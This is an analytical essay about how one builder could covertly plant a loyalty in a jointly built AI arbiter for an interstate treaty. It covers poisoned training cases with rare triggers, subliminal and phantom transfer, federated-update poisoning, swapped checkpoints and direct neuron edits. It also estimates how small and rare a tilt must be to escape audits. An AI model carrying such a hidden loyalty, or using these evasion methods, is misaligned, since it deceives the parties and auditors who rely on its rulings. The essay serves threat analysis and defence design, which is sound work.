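# Hidden loyalties planted by one party during joint construction of a shared AI enforcer

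## What is a jointly built AI enforcer, and what would a hidden loyalty in it be?

A jointly built AI enforcer, or arbiter for short, is an AI system that several parties build together to judge and enforce an agreement between them. The parties might be states with an arms treaty, or companies with a pact on how fast to develop a dangerous technology. No treaty has such an arbiter yet, and one example, Consensus-1, comes from fiction. The idea appeals to rivals who have no court above them. An obvious weakness is that one builder might secretly train the arbiter to take its side. This would be a hidden loyalty, a disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model, without telling the others, to advance one actor's interests.

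Suppose State A and State B sign a treaty capping how many large AI data centres each may run. They agree to build an AI arbiter that will read satellite images, power-grid records and inspectors' reports, and rule on whether either state has broken the cap. If it finds a breach, it pays out money that both states have placed in escrow. A has the better engineers and most of the suppliers. A wants the arbiter to decide close cases in A's favour but rule correctly in plain ones, because B would soon abandon an openly biased arbiter. Here A is the planting party, the builder who inserts a loyalty, and B is the checking party, the builder who tries to make sure there isn't one.

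### Why rivals might want an arbiter

Unlike two firms in one country, states mostly have no court to enforce their agreements, and agreements about AI raise further problems. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, lists several: monitoring that intrudes on state secrets, promises to share AI's benefits that may lapse once the other side has done its part, and AI agents that exploit loopholes in the text. It proposes that each state deploy agents that obey their own government unless an order would breach the treaty. But B would then have to trust agents that A built. With a shared arbiter, B would have only one system to worry about, and would have helped build it. An arbiter might also ease the monitoring problem, since A's grid records would go to the arbiter and not to B's intelligence service.

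Rivals cooperate on sensitive technology when it serves their interests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. They add that rivals also cooperate to make each other's behaviour more predictable, as with the Open Skies surveillance flights, and to split costs too large for one country, as with the International Space Station. They also warn that a partner may place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure.

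An arbiter would not help parties who cannot agree on terms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe but came close to one because bargaining nearly failed.

### Joint construction

The idea of building the enforcer together goes back at least to 2009. In online posts that year, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, discussed how two AI systems might make a binding deal without a trusted third party. He credited the method to Tim Freeman. In Freeman's version, a machine proves to another what program it runs by building a successor while the other watches, then transferring its resources to the successor and shutting down. Dai noticed that the same procedure would let two machines merge. They first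 bargain over a decision rule for a common successor. They then build the successor together, each watching to make sure that it runs the agreed rule, before transferring everything they own to it and shutting down.

Dai reduced the scheme to a small game. Each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. A player may then transfer its resources to the machine, which makes the player's moves from then on. A prisoner's dilemma follows, in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other side gets 0. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if everybody has transferred and defects otherwise. A player who holds back faces a machine that defects and gets at most 1, compared with 3 for joining, so neither player gains by backing out.

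Readers of the posts worked out that, with two players, the merger can support any outcome that gives each player at least its security value, the payoff it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. So the scheme replaces the court but, as Dai said, leaves the bargaining to the parties.

Dai also said that he was assuming the technology for watching the construction. A and B's arrangement depends mostly on that assumption, which is harder to accept for a modern AI model than for the machines Dai had in mind. His machines run source code that both sides have agreed on, so the watchers can read the program beforehand and compare the finished machine with it. A trained model has no equivalent program to check against. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that developers of ordinary software write instructions, whereas a frontier model acquires its behaviour from patterns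 in its training data, so a security tool that flags changed lines of code has nothing comparable to flag. A and B can agree on how to train their arbiter, but they cannot tell from the training recipe how it will rule.

States also continue to exist after the handover, so A will still have its engineers and suppliers whenever the arbiter needs a repair or an update.

### One model, two adversaries

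Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, gave the problem its modern form in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how two states hostile to each other could both trust the same model. Shulman began with ordinary software, where the problem is already hard. If Windows contained backdoors for the CIA, Russia or China could buy a copy and have their cybersecurity agencies search it. Finding even one backdoor would justify dropping the supplier. But the agencies could not find every flaw, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the software was safe.

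The software that runs an AI model has the same weakness, and training can also produce a backdoor in the model itself. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or situation, the trigger, is present. Shulman described a model that behaves normally until it meets a stimulus that would never arise by chance, and then switches sides. His example was a military contractor with a code word that makes the US military's AI systems start working for the contractor. He extended the worry to AI that several states develop under a treaty, where every member needs to know that the system will not betray the project for any other member.

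Shulman thought the difficulty was temporary. Once AI science becomes textbook knowledge, each side can train its own adviser and compare. The hard period is early on, when one side is ahead. The lagging side has little ability to assess the leader's system, and the leader is reluctant to hand over its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) because they are a large part of its bargaining strength. An agreement to build jointly might settle who gets the weights, but it would not give B's engineers A's experience in reading them.

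Shulman was tentative about remedies. He wanted each faction to have people it trusts involved in creating, training and auditing the model. He also wanted research on how to locate a planted disposition and how to make it harmless even if it can't be found, perhaps by further training or by a majority vote among systems. Wiblin suggested retraining from shared data as a check. Shulman thought this would help but was too optimistic as a full answer.

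### What counts as a hidden loyalty

Two years later, Kwon and colleagues (2026) defined the threat in a research agenda, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They call a model secretly loyal when it advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. In the example, A is both the planting party and the principal, but these can be different actors. A third state could bribe one of A's engineers to plant a loyalty to it without A or B knowing.

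The agenda sorts loyalties by breadth of activation and breadth of action. Activation ranges from one fixed trigger to a model that continuously assesses whether the situation offers an opportunity to act. Action ranges from one fixed response to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. If the arbiter finds "no breach" whenever A's filing contains a certain odd phrase, its loyalty is narrow on both dimensions. With a broad loyalty, the arbiter might weigh in every case how much A stands to gain and how likely B is to notice, then choose between slanting a finding of fact, asking for more evidence, and ruling honestly to protect its reputation. A loyalty can also be narrow on one dimension and broad on the other, such as when a fixed trigger sets off open-ended help.

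Banerjee and Aarne add that whether an attack produces a simple backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty may depend on the model rather than the attack. The same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias could give a more capable one a goal it schemes to achieve. A and B would presumably want a very capable arbiter, which could make a sophisticated loyalty more likely.

A statistical version of the definition comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models to be loyal to a particular politician. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act; otherwise it behaved as a normal assistant. Write c for the activating condition. A narrow loyalty to A then means

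P(output favours A | c, loyal model) > P(output favours A | c, baseline model),

with no difference between the two models when c is absent. Lamerton and Roger could measure this gap because they had the baseline, the model as it was before they altered it. B has no honest twin of the arbiter to hold beside the real one, and it does not know c.

The definition excludes biases that the parties openly agree to. For example, the treaty might give an accused state the benefit of the doubt, or allow the poorer party more time to answer. Such terms may disadvantage one party, but both can read and negotiate them. Kwon and colleagues make the same distinction for commercial models, where governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can address loyalties that a developer includes in its published rules.

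It also leaves out loyalties that arise by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the source of a hidden motive (an attacker, or the training process itself) from its content (loyalty to someone, or something else). The two are independent. An extremist could plant an ideology that serves no principal, and a model could drift into favouring its maker without anyone intending it. The essay suggests that something like this drift may have happened when Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering. The arbiter could drift in the same way if most of its training text came from A's newspapers and courts.

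Whether a loyalty was planted or arose by accident matters to B in practice. A deliberate planter can learn which tests B will use and keep refining the loyalty until the model passes them, whereas nobody refines an accidental goal this way. But a planter has a reputation to lose, so threats of punishment may work, and its task is harder because it has to instill one exact loyalty. B also has only a few likely principals to check, starting with A and then the suppliers and a few other states, while an accidental goal could be almost anything.

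In joint construction, A has a right to work inside the pipeline, so B cannot lock it out and has to watch it work. This removes a reassurance in the essay, which assumes that an attacker starts outside and has to get in through an entrance the defenders control, leaving traces on the way. Even if B finds a lean towards A, A can say it came from newspapers in the training data. According to the essay, that excuse should become less convincing where a loyalty shows signs of having been designed to stay hidden, but a mild lean towards a famous country might not show any.

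### How a model is made, and where one builder could interfere

Training begins with a network whose weights are random numbers. The builders collect data and write code that sets the network's structure and the rule for updating its weights. They also choose a random seed, a number the computer uses to generate the random parts of the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data.

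Pretraining, the long first stage, uses bulk data. The model predicts the next piece of a text, the program measures the error, and every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight.

The program repeats this over trillions of words. Post-training then shapes the model's conduct in shorter stages. The builders show the model good answers to imitate, then let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts they like. The arbiter would learn the treaty and its rules of evidence during post-training. Throughout training, the builders save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. The last checkpoint is the arbiter, and its operators load it onto the chips that will run it.

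| Part of the process | What a planting party could do there |
|---|---|
| Data | Add or select examples that teach the tilt |
| Code | Change which data the run uses, or how it scores answers |
| Random seed | Pass off a seed it picked on purpose as a random one |
| Pretraining | Steer a source of bulk text before the builders collect it |
| Post-training | Slip in examples or rewards, or run an extra stage in private |
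| Checkpoints | Swap a saved copy for one it trained elsewhere |
| Final weights | Edit the numbers directly |
| Chips and their software | Make the hardware compute something other than what the code specifies |

Banerjee and Aarne see the main danger as data poisoning, which is adding or choosing training examples to plant a behaviour. An outsider can try to poison pretraining data through public text, but cannot tell whether the poison will survive filtering or work as planned, and they doubt that such a blunt method can instil a sophisticated loyalty. Poisoning the post-training data is more precise and, in a company, usually takes an insider. They worry much less about crude damage to the weights, because it makes the model's error jump visibly compared with the logged checkpoints. They are concerned that someone could swap a checkpoint, and favour signing each one and verifying its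 origin.

Their ranking assumes one company defending itself against spies and disloyal staff. The order could be different between A and B. Both states would have legitimate access to post-training, so the barrier that protects a company at that stage would be missing. A state that makes the chips may also have options that no disloyal employee has.

Whether a hidden loyalty survives also depends on when it is planted. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) considers a year-long training run in which somebody plants a loyalty in month nine. The remaining three months of honest training might wear it away, unless the planter also taught the model to resist change. The end of the run is the safest time for a planter, since no training follows. But developers now keep updating models after release, and A and B would have to update theirs whenever the technology under treaty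 changed. Each update would give A another chance to plant a loyalty, but B might also unknowingly remove one that A had planted earlier.

### Why a slight, rare tilt would be enough

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares a secretly loyal system to a human spy who pretends to serve normally. To serve A's purposes, such a system would hardly have to do anything.

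Suppose the arbiter issues 1,000 rulings a year, and 50 of them are close enough that an honest arbiter would decide for A half the time. A hidden loyalty to A raises that to 60%. A then wins an average of 30 close cases a year instead of 25, and the other 995 rulings are unaffected. B learns very little from counting one year's results, because an honest arbiter would give A 30 or more of the 50 about one year in ten by luck. B needs about 150 close cases, or three years of them, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the tilt with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. If A settles for 52%, it gains one extra ruling a year, and B needs nearly 3,900 close cases, which would take about 77 years.

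B's real position would be worse than this, because disputes are not labeled as close and nobody knows the fair rate. Some treaties may also depend on a single ruling in twenty years, and if the hidden loyalty affects only that ruling, B would have no series of results to count.

B can also test the arbiter before the handover by giving it thousands of invented cases with the two states' names swapped. This should work well against an ordinary bias, which gives A a reason to make the bias depend on some condition that B's tests are unlikely to include. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a similar design, a model that is honest and helpful on 99% of queries but nudges its answers towards North Korea's framing when the subject is the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions.

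Such a design can misfire because training often teaches a model something broader than its trainer intended. The same essay gives the example of the model loyal to North Korea, which might come to favour authoritarian governments in general, and an evaluator would soon notice that. An arbiter trained to favour A in close cases might likewise start favouring every accused party, including B. The essay argues that such misfires probably won't protect anyone for long, because in the experiments it reviews, including Lamerton and Roger's, the planted loyalties stayed within the limits their makers had set.

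## How could one builder plant a loyalty through the training data?

Suppose A and B each agree to supply 5,000 worked cases for the arbiter's post-training. Each case contains a dispute, the evidence, and the ruling the arbiter should learn to give. Each state may read the other's cases. A wants the arbiter to favor A in close cases, but only when A's filing cites its power-grid records in a certain unusual form. So A includes some close cases with that citation, all of which it wins, and some without it, which are decided on the merits.

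Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on all the cases together. A general bias towards A would raise the error on the even-handed cases, but a bias that appears only with the citation fits all the cases, so training tends to settle on it. B's cases don't interfere, because none of them contains the citation. A's examples without the citation have the same rulings an honest arbiter would give, so ordinary behaviour barely changes.

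Researchers described backdoors of this kind in image classifiers as early as 2017. A loyalty is harder to build than those backdoors because the AI must learn to recognize a type of situation and respond by giving the builder a type of help.

### A loyalty to one politician

The experiment closest to A's plan is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026). Lamerton and Roger used three open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained each model on invented conversations until it encouraged extremists to act, even violently, on behalf of one politician, whom they identify in a post about the work as Emmanuel Macron. When an extremist wanted to help Giorgia Meloni instead, the model refused to advise anything illegal or harmful.

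In new conversations, written by a different AI system from those that wrote the training data, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when it should have, at all three model sizes. It also appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that involved Macron but lacked the activating condition, and in at most 1% of those about someone else. In a 7-billion-parameter version trained without contrasting examples, those rates were 22% for conversations without the condition and 19% for those about other politicians, mainly ones politically similar to Macron. A builder who left out contrasting examples would therefore give B more to notice.

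To check ordinary behaviour, Lamerton and Roger compared the probabilities that the original and altered models gave to each next word in everyday chats. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

average of log(original model's probability ÷ altered model's probability),

where the average follows the original model's own choice of words. It is zero for identical models. For the 7-billion-parameter model it was 0.0043, meaning that the altered model gave the original's words a probability only about 0.4% lower on average.

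Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, which test a model by its answers alone. They tried five methods with prepared prompts: asking the model outright, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private notes, dropping the chat format, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation too. They collected 30 answers per method from each model, at several levels of prior knowledge.

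| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate of any method on the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the activating condition | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the principal's name | 17% |

At a fifth level, the auditor knew both the principal and the condition, so they only had to confirm a suspicion. At this level, the prepared prompts drew the loyal behaviour out of the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for Macron and 4% to 8% of the time for four other politicians.

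Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from the AI company Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model. Petri's scores did not reliably separate loyal models from ordinary ones at the first four levels. At the fifth level, Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts themselves and found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the altered models. But the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, because such extreme prompts can push an ordinary model into bad advice. An auditor therefore has to compare how a model treats the suspected principal with how it treats similar people, and can't rely on a single alarming answer.

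These results are bad for B, but the samples were small. Zero detections in 30 answers is consistent with a true detection rate of nearly 10%. The loyalty also appeared less reliably outside the kind of conversation used to test it, so some audits may have failed because there was little to find. That would hardly reassure B if A's real filings resembled the training examples more than B's tests did.

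B does have one advantage over an auditor at the first level, since it already suspects A. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal against every plausible condition, but warn that this soon becomes too expensive. Testing five principals against 1,000 conditions, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 100,000 conversations. A state could afford that, but it would still have to think of the right condition to test.

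Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into everyday ones at three dilutions, and the loyalty still appeared 55% to 65% of the time. They drew 100 conversations from each mixture and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each was.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
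|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Precision fell from 71% to 33%, though the trend is rough because the counts are so small. A sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so between a third and a half of them received the top rating. That would be enough to start an investigation, as Lamerton and Roger say. But these conversations openly encouraged violence, while A's poisoned cases would be close rulings that a reasonable judge might have made, with no alarming content for a monitor to flag.

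### How much poison it takes

B doesn't seem to be able to prevent simple backdoors by diluting A's poisoned data with clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

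The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the effect of the poison.

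The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes an AI agent use a software tool without the user's knowledge. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors commonly took hold with about 1,000 or more. If the arbiter were similar, limiting A to 5,000 cases would still let it supply about five times that many.

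In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives honest post-training, which Souly and colleagues had not tested a year earlier. Hu's team poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, aiming to make the finished agent run a harmful command when it saw a trigger. They then post-trained the models on clean data. The largest model still ran the command on 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of characters, and on 92.7% when it was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

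These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. That suits an attacker who gets many tries, but if A cares about one ruling, it probably gets only one try and would have a lower chance of success. The rare trigger also became much less effective with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), it worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens and reliably produced gibberish in models with no post-training. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough for a crude effect, while a specific action that survives honest training seems to need many more.

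The ordinary trigger is more worrying for B. The backdoor worked on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general pattern. An arbiter's case files would be full of the names of A's ministries and power stations. If one of those names were the trigger, A would not have to slip anything odd into a filing, and B couldn't remove the name without ruining the evidence. Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models, though they could not test models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

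Later honest training can weaken a backdoor or strengthen it. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) examines a planted habit of consulting an outside source of answers, and reports that honest reward-based training reinforces the habit if the trigger comes up often enough in that training. B therefore could not assume that a final stage of clean training would remove a loyalty A had planted.

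### Poison that reads as harmless

A might also supply data that B could inspect without finding anything wrong. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered with enthusiasm about cats.

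The effect worked when teacher and student started from the same model, and almost vanished when they did not. A short calculation suggests why. Let the teacher's weights be w + d, where w is the starting point it shares with the student and d is the small change that gave it the trait. The student takes one small training step to match the teacher's output on some input. To a first approximation, the student's movement in the direction d is proportional to

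learning rate × (teacher's output − student's output)²,

which is never negative. So on any input, including a list of numbers, the student either moves towards the teacher's trait or stays where it is. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee, because the change d may mean nothing in its network.

A would have the right starting point because, as a joint builder, it would hold copies of the arbiter's checkpoints. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends treating any data generated partway through training with extra caution and using it only after someone has traced and vetted its origin. The simplest rule for A and B would be to ban examples written by any copy of the arbiter that one side has handled alone.

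Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of training task, but unevenly. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time and a preference for giraffes not at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect in its title to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, a full training run might be much less vulnerable.

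A may not need to supply any text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can be passed on through the scores a judging model gives. If A provided the model that grades the arbiter's practice rulings, B would have to worry about the scores as well as the documents.

Other methods might detect such signals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that ordinary inspection of the data would miss them. But in one version of the effect, it found that the data would cause weight changes that line up with the teacher's hidden trait, which might lead to a way of auditing data by its effect on a model. White-box audits, which examine a model's weights and internal activity, may also help. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights.

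In February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues got a similar effect between unrelated models in *Phantom Transfer*. Until then, the need for a shared starting point had looked like a serious limit on the attack. The researchers told Google's Gemma 3 to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then filtered out every answer with a detectable reference to the target. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining answers, named Reagan as its favourite in about 80% of test questions, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

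Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, they gave a judging model a full description of the attack and the target. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers for any of the four main targets, and after this cleaning GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time. Having another model reword every answer lowered that figure only to 60%. The researchers suspect that models learn common associations between turns of phrase and particular people or countries, so a writing style can convey an attitude that no single sentence expresses.

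B could limit this kind of poison more easily than Souly and colleagues' trigger, because the poison's strength depended on its share of the data. With 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000, it was as strong as with 4,000 among 10,000. B could weaken it by insisting that A supply only a small part of the post-training data. But equal contributions might not be safe, because Draganov and colleagues also used a half-poisoned set to plant a conditional version, in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism.

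The conditional version was also harder to catch afterwards. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models that favored Reagan unconditionally, a judge noticed something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for an unaltered model. Direct questioning worked much less well on the conditional models.

A could also exploit a model's tendency to generalise. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as the name of a dog. No single example would have alarmed a reader, but the model inferred whom the details described and began to answer as Hitler. It could learn to do so only when a question was in a particular format, which makes the behaviour a backdoor.

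A might add hundreds of sound rulings to the arbiter's training data in favour of states that share A's legal system, geography and kind of power grid. No ruling would mention A, but the arbiter might generalise from them and favour states like A.

A reader who knows what to look for has a better chance here. When Draganov and colleagues told a judging model what to look for, it caught every poisoned example in two of Betley and colleagues' datasets. A simpler check, which compared word frequencies, caught one dataset but missed the other completely. B knows roughly what to look for, because it knows whom A would want to favour. It should read A's cases one by one and also examine them as a set to see who wins and under what circumstances.

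B should also keep its filtering methods secret. Forethought warns that an attacker who can test poisoned data against the defender's filter may be able to keep adjusting the data until it passes. Secrecy is awkward in a joint project, because A might fairly ask why B rejected some of its cases. B could agree with A in advance on the grounds for rejection, without revealing the software it uses to find cases that meet them.

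### When each builder trains on its own data

A and B may not want to pool their cases at all, because the files would contain grid records and inspectors' reports that each state keeps secret. Federated learning would let them avoid this. Each contributor trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a coordinator only the resulting change in the weights, called an update. With n contributors, the coordinator then computes

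new weights = old weights + (sum of all updates ÷ n)

and sends the result back for another round.

The drawback is that B can no longer read A's examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out this danger in an early paper, *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*. *FedGraph* (2026) explains that a dishonest contributor can choose the trigger, the amount of poisoned data, how to train on it, and which updates to send. It also calls the effect of such attacks on large language models underexplored, though more results have appeared this year.

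In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that share small sets of added weights directly, with no coordinator. One dishonest participant gave its partners a backdoor that made their models refuse prompts containing a trigger, although the partners had never seen a poisoned example. The backdoor worked 48% to 63% of the time. A check that lets each partner reject suspicious weights, without knowing the trigger, cut this to at most 2.2%. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that their defence reduced attack success by 68% on a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned among parties that did not trust each other.

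These defences may not work with only two builders. In Biswas and colleagues' scheme, other partners can still catch a backdoor that one partner misses, but B would have no other partners. A's update would make up half of the average. The two updates would differ even if A were honest, because the states have different data, so B could not tell from a difference alone whether anything was wrong. Adding neutral states as builders would help, as long as A did not control them.

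The coordinator could also cheat. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a central server that planted advertising in a shared question-answering model without ever seeing the contributors' data. The backdoor gradually faded when contributors trained their copies further on clean examples. That remedy suits hospitals or companies that each keep their own copy, but A and B need a single arbiter. If B privately trained the arbiter further to clean it, A would have as much reason to suspect it as B had before.

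Splitting up the model itself is no safer. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a small shared model by editing the weights in just one slice of it (*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*).

A could also plant a loyalty through B's data by leaving poisoned examples on public websites that B was likely to use. *ProtegoFed* (2026) shows that a shared model can acquire a backdoor even when every contributor behaves honestly, because some of them have collected poisoned data from outside. If the backdoor were discovered, it would be traced to B's contribution.

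### Could data alone plant a broad loyalty?

So far, experiments have mostly planted fixed behaviours or simple attitudes. Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to plant a broad loyalty the same way.

One side expects planting a loyalty to be much harder than linking a phrase to a response. The model has to learn a lasting disposition to pursue A's interests, recognise chances to do so in cases unlike any in its training, and weigh the risk of being caught. Teaching this should take many more examples, which would leave B more to find. Lamerton and Roger's comparison of the two on the same 7-billion-parameter model offers some support. A fixed phrase that triggered a declaration of love for Macron worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. Banerjee and Aarne's doubts about poisoned pretraining text also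 lend this view some support.

The other side replies that a capable model has already learned most of what a hidden loyalty requires. Its training text covers who A is, what A's government wants, and how people who secretly favour one side behave, through many accounts of spies, lobbyists and biased officials. Further training would only have to connect this knowledge to a cue. On this view, a secret partisan is another character the model can play, and Betley and colleagues showed that a model can take on a character from a few hints.

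The second argument seems stronger as evidence of what the model knows than of what it would do. Answering in Hitler's voice for a few sentences is far from pursuing someone's interests over years of varied cases while avoiding detection. But Lamerton and Roger's comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because the loyalty it tested was narrow and had to overcome the model's training against encouraging violence. A declaration of love did not have to overcome that training, which may explain part of the gap. An arbiter has no similar training against deciding a close case for A.

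Some toy models do have broad loyalties. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, a public collection of small models for testing detection methods, includes some with a hidden preference for a brand of soft drink, which they express unprompted on relevant topics. But favoring a drink requires no strategy, and none of the experiments above produced a model that weighs its principal's gain against the risk of discovery, using data that a suspicious reader had passed as clean. Forethought lists a similar open problem: whether harmless-looking data could teach a model to insert a security flaw only where a reviewer would struggle to notice it.

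A might not need anything so sophisticated. A mild preference could be enough to win 30 close cases a year instead of 25, and Draganov and colleagues have shown that preferences can pass through data that looks clean. A would still want a trigger to get past tests that swap the two states' names. It is uncertain how far such a preference would affect rulings, because Draganov and colleagues measured what their models named as a favourite and did not test whether a model that prefers the United Kingdom would also decide a close case in that country's favour.

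## How could a concealed training stage or an edit to the weights plant one?

Even after B has read all of A's cases and rejected the doubtful ones, A can plant a loyalty without changing the agreed data. It can train a copy of the arbiter on cases that B never sees and replace the original with that copy, or it can change some of the weights directly.

Secretly training an altered copy of the model has advantages for A over poisoning the shared data. Nobody else will read A's training examples, so they don't have to look harmless, and A can privately refine the copy against B's known tests. A already holds copies of the checkpoints, so it only needs a chance to swap the files.

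A could plant a loyalty at several points in a long training run. When machines fail, the builders restart from the last checkpoint, and A could substitute an altered one. After training, engineers often convert the weights to a more compact format, which changes nearly every number and gives A an innocent reason to deliver a different file. Companies already face a version of this problem. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned checkpoint, like a poisoned dataset, can lead an AI coding agent to run an attacker's code.

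### How small a hidden stage could be

A common rule of thumb for the cost of training is

computing operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

The hidden stage trains the same model as the main run, so the ratio of their compute depends only on the number of tokens in each. Suppose A and B pretrain on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days, and A needs 60,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each for the hidden stage. Lamerton and Roger used about that many conversations to train a model to be loyal to a politician.

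| Hidden stage | Share of pretraining compute | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the conversations | 0.0004% | 31 seconds |
| Ten attempts, with three passes each | 0.012% | 16 minutes |
| A reward-based stage costing 1,000 times the first row | 0.4% | Nearly 9 hours |

The first row may understate the computing time A would need, because Lamerton and Roger's largest model had only 32 billion weights and the loyalty they planted was narrow. Nobody has published how much computing time it takes to plant a broad loyalty in a leading model. But even the amount in the last row is small enough to pass as a day lost to repairs. A could also do the training on its own machines, and then even an exact account of the shared cluster's computing time would not reveal it.

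The training logs might not reveal a swap either, because a careful one could cause a much smaller jump in error than the crude damage Banerjee and Aarne had in mind. In everyday chats, Lamerton and Roger's altered model differed from the original by 0.0043 on a scale where a large model's pretraining error is typically around 2. If the difference on bulk text were similar, the swap would raise the error by about 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between batches. B would do better to compare the files, using hash commitments that both states publish as each checkpoint is saved.

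### Changing a few neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that an attacker may not need a training stage. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe a method called Lazarus, which edits a model's dormant neurons. These are small units in the network that rarely activate, so removing them barely changes the model's predictions. The researchers rewrote fewer than ten of them so that a trigger, such as a date, would force the model to write a short command.

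In an agent with 8 billion weights, the edit changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000 and was fitted using 23 example sessions. The agent then wrote the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of those that didn't. A 27-billion-weight model was harder to control, and the edit worked 51% of the time with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. After the edit, that model still performed about as well as the original on a mathematics exam and a test of computer work.

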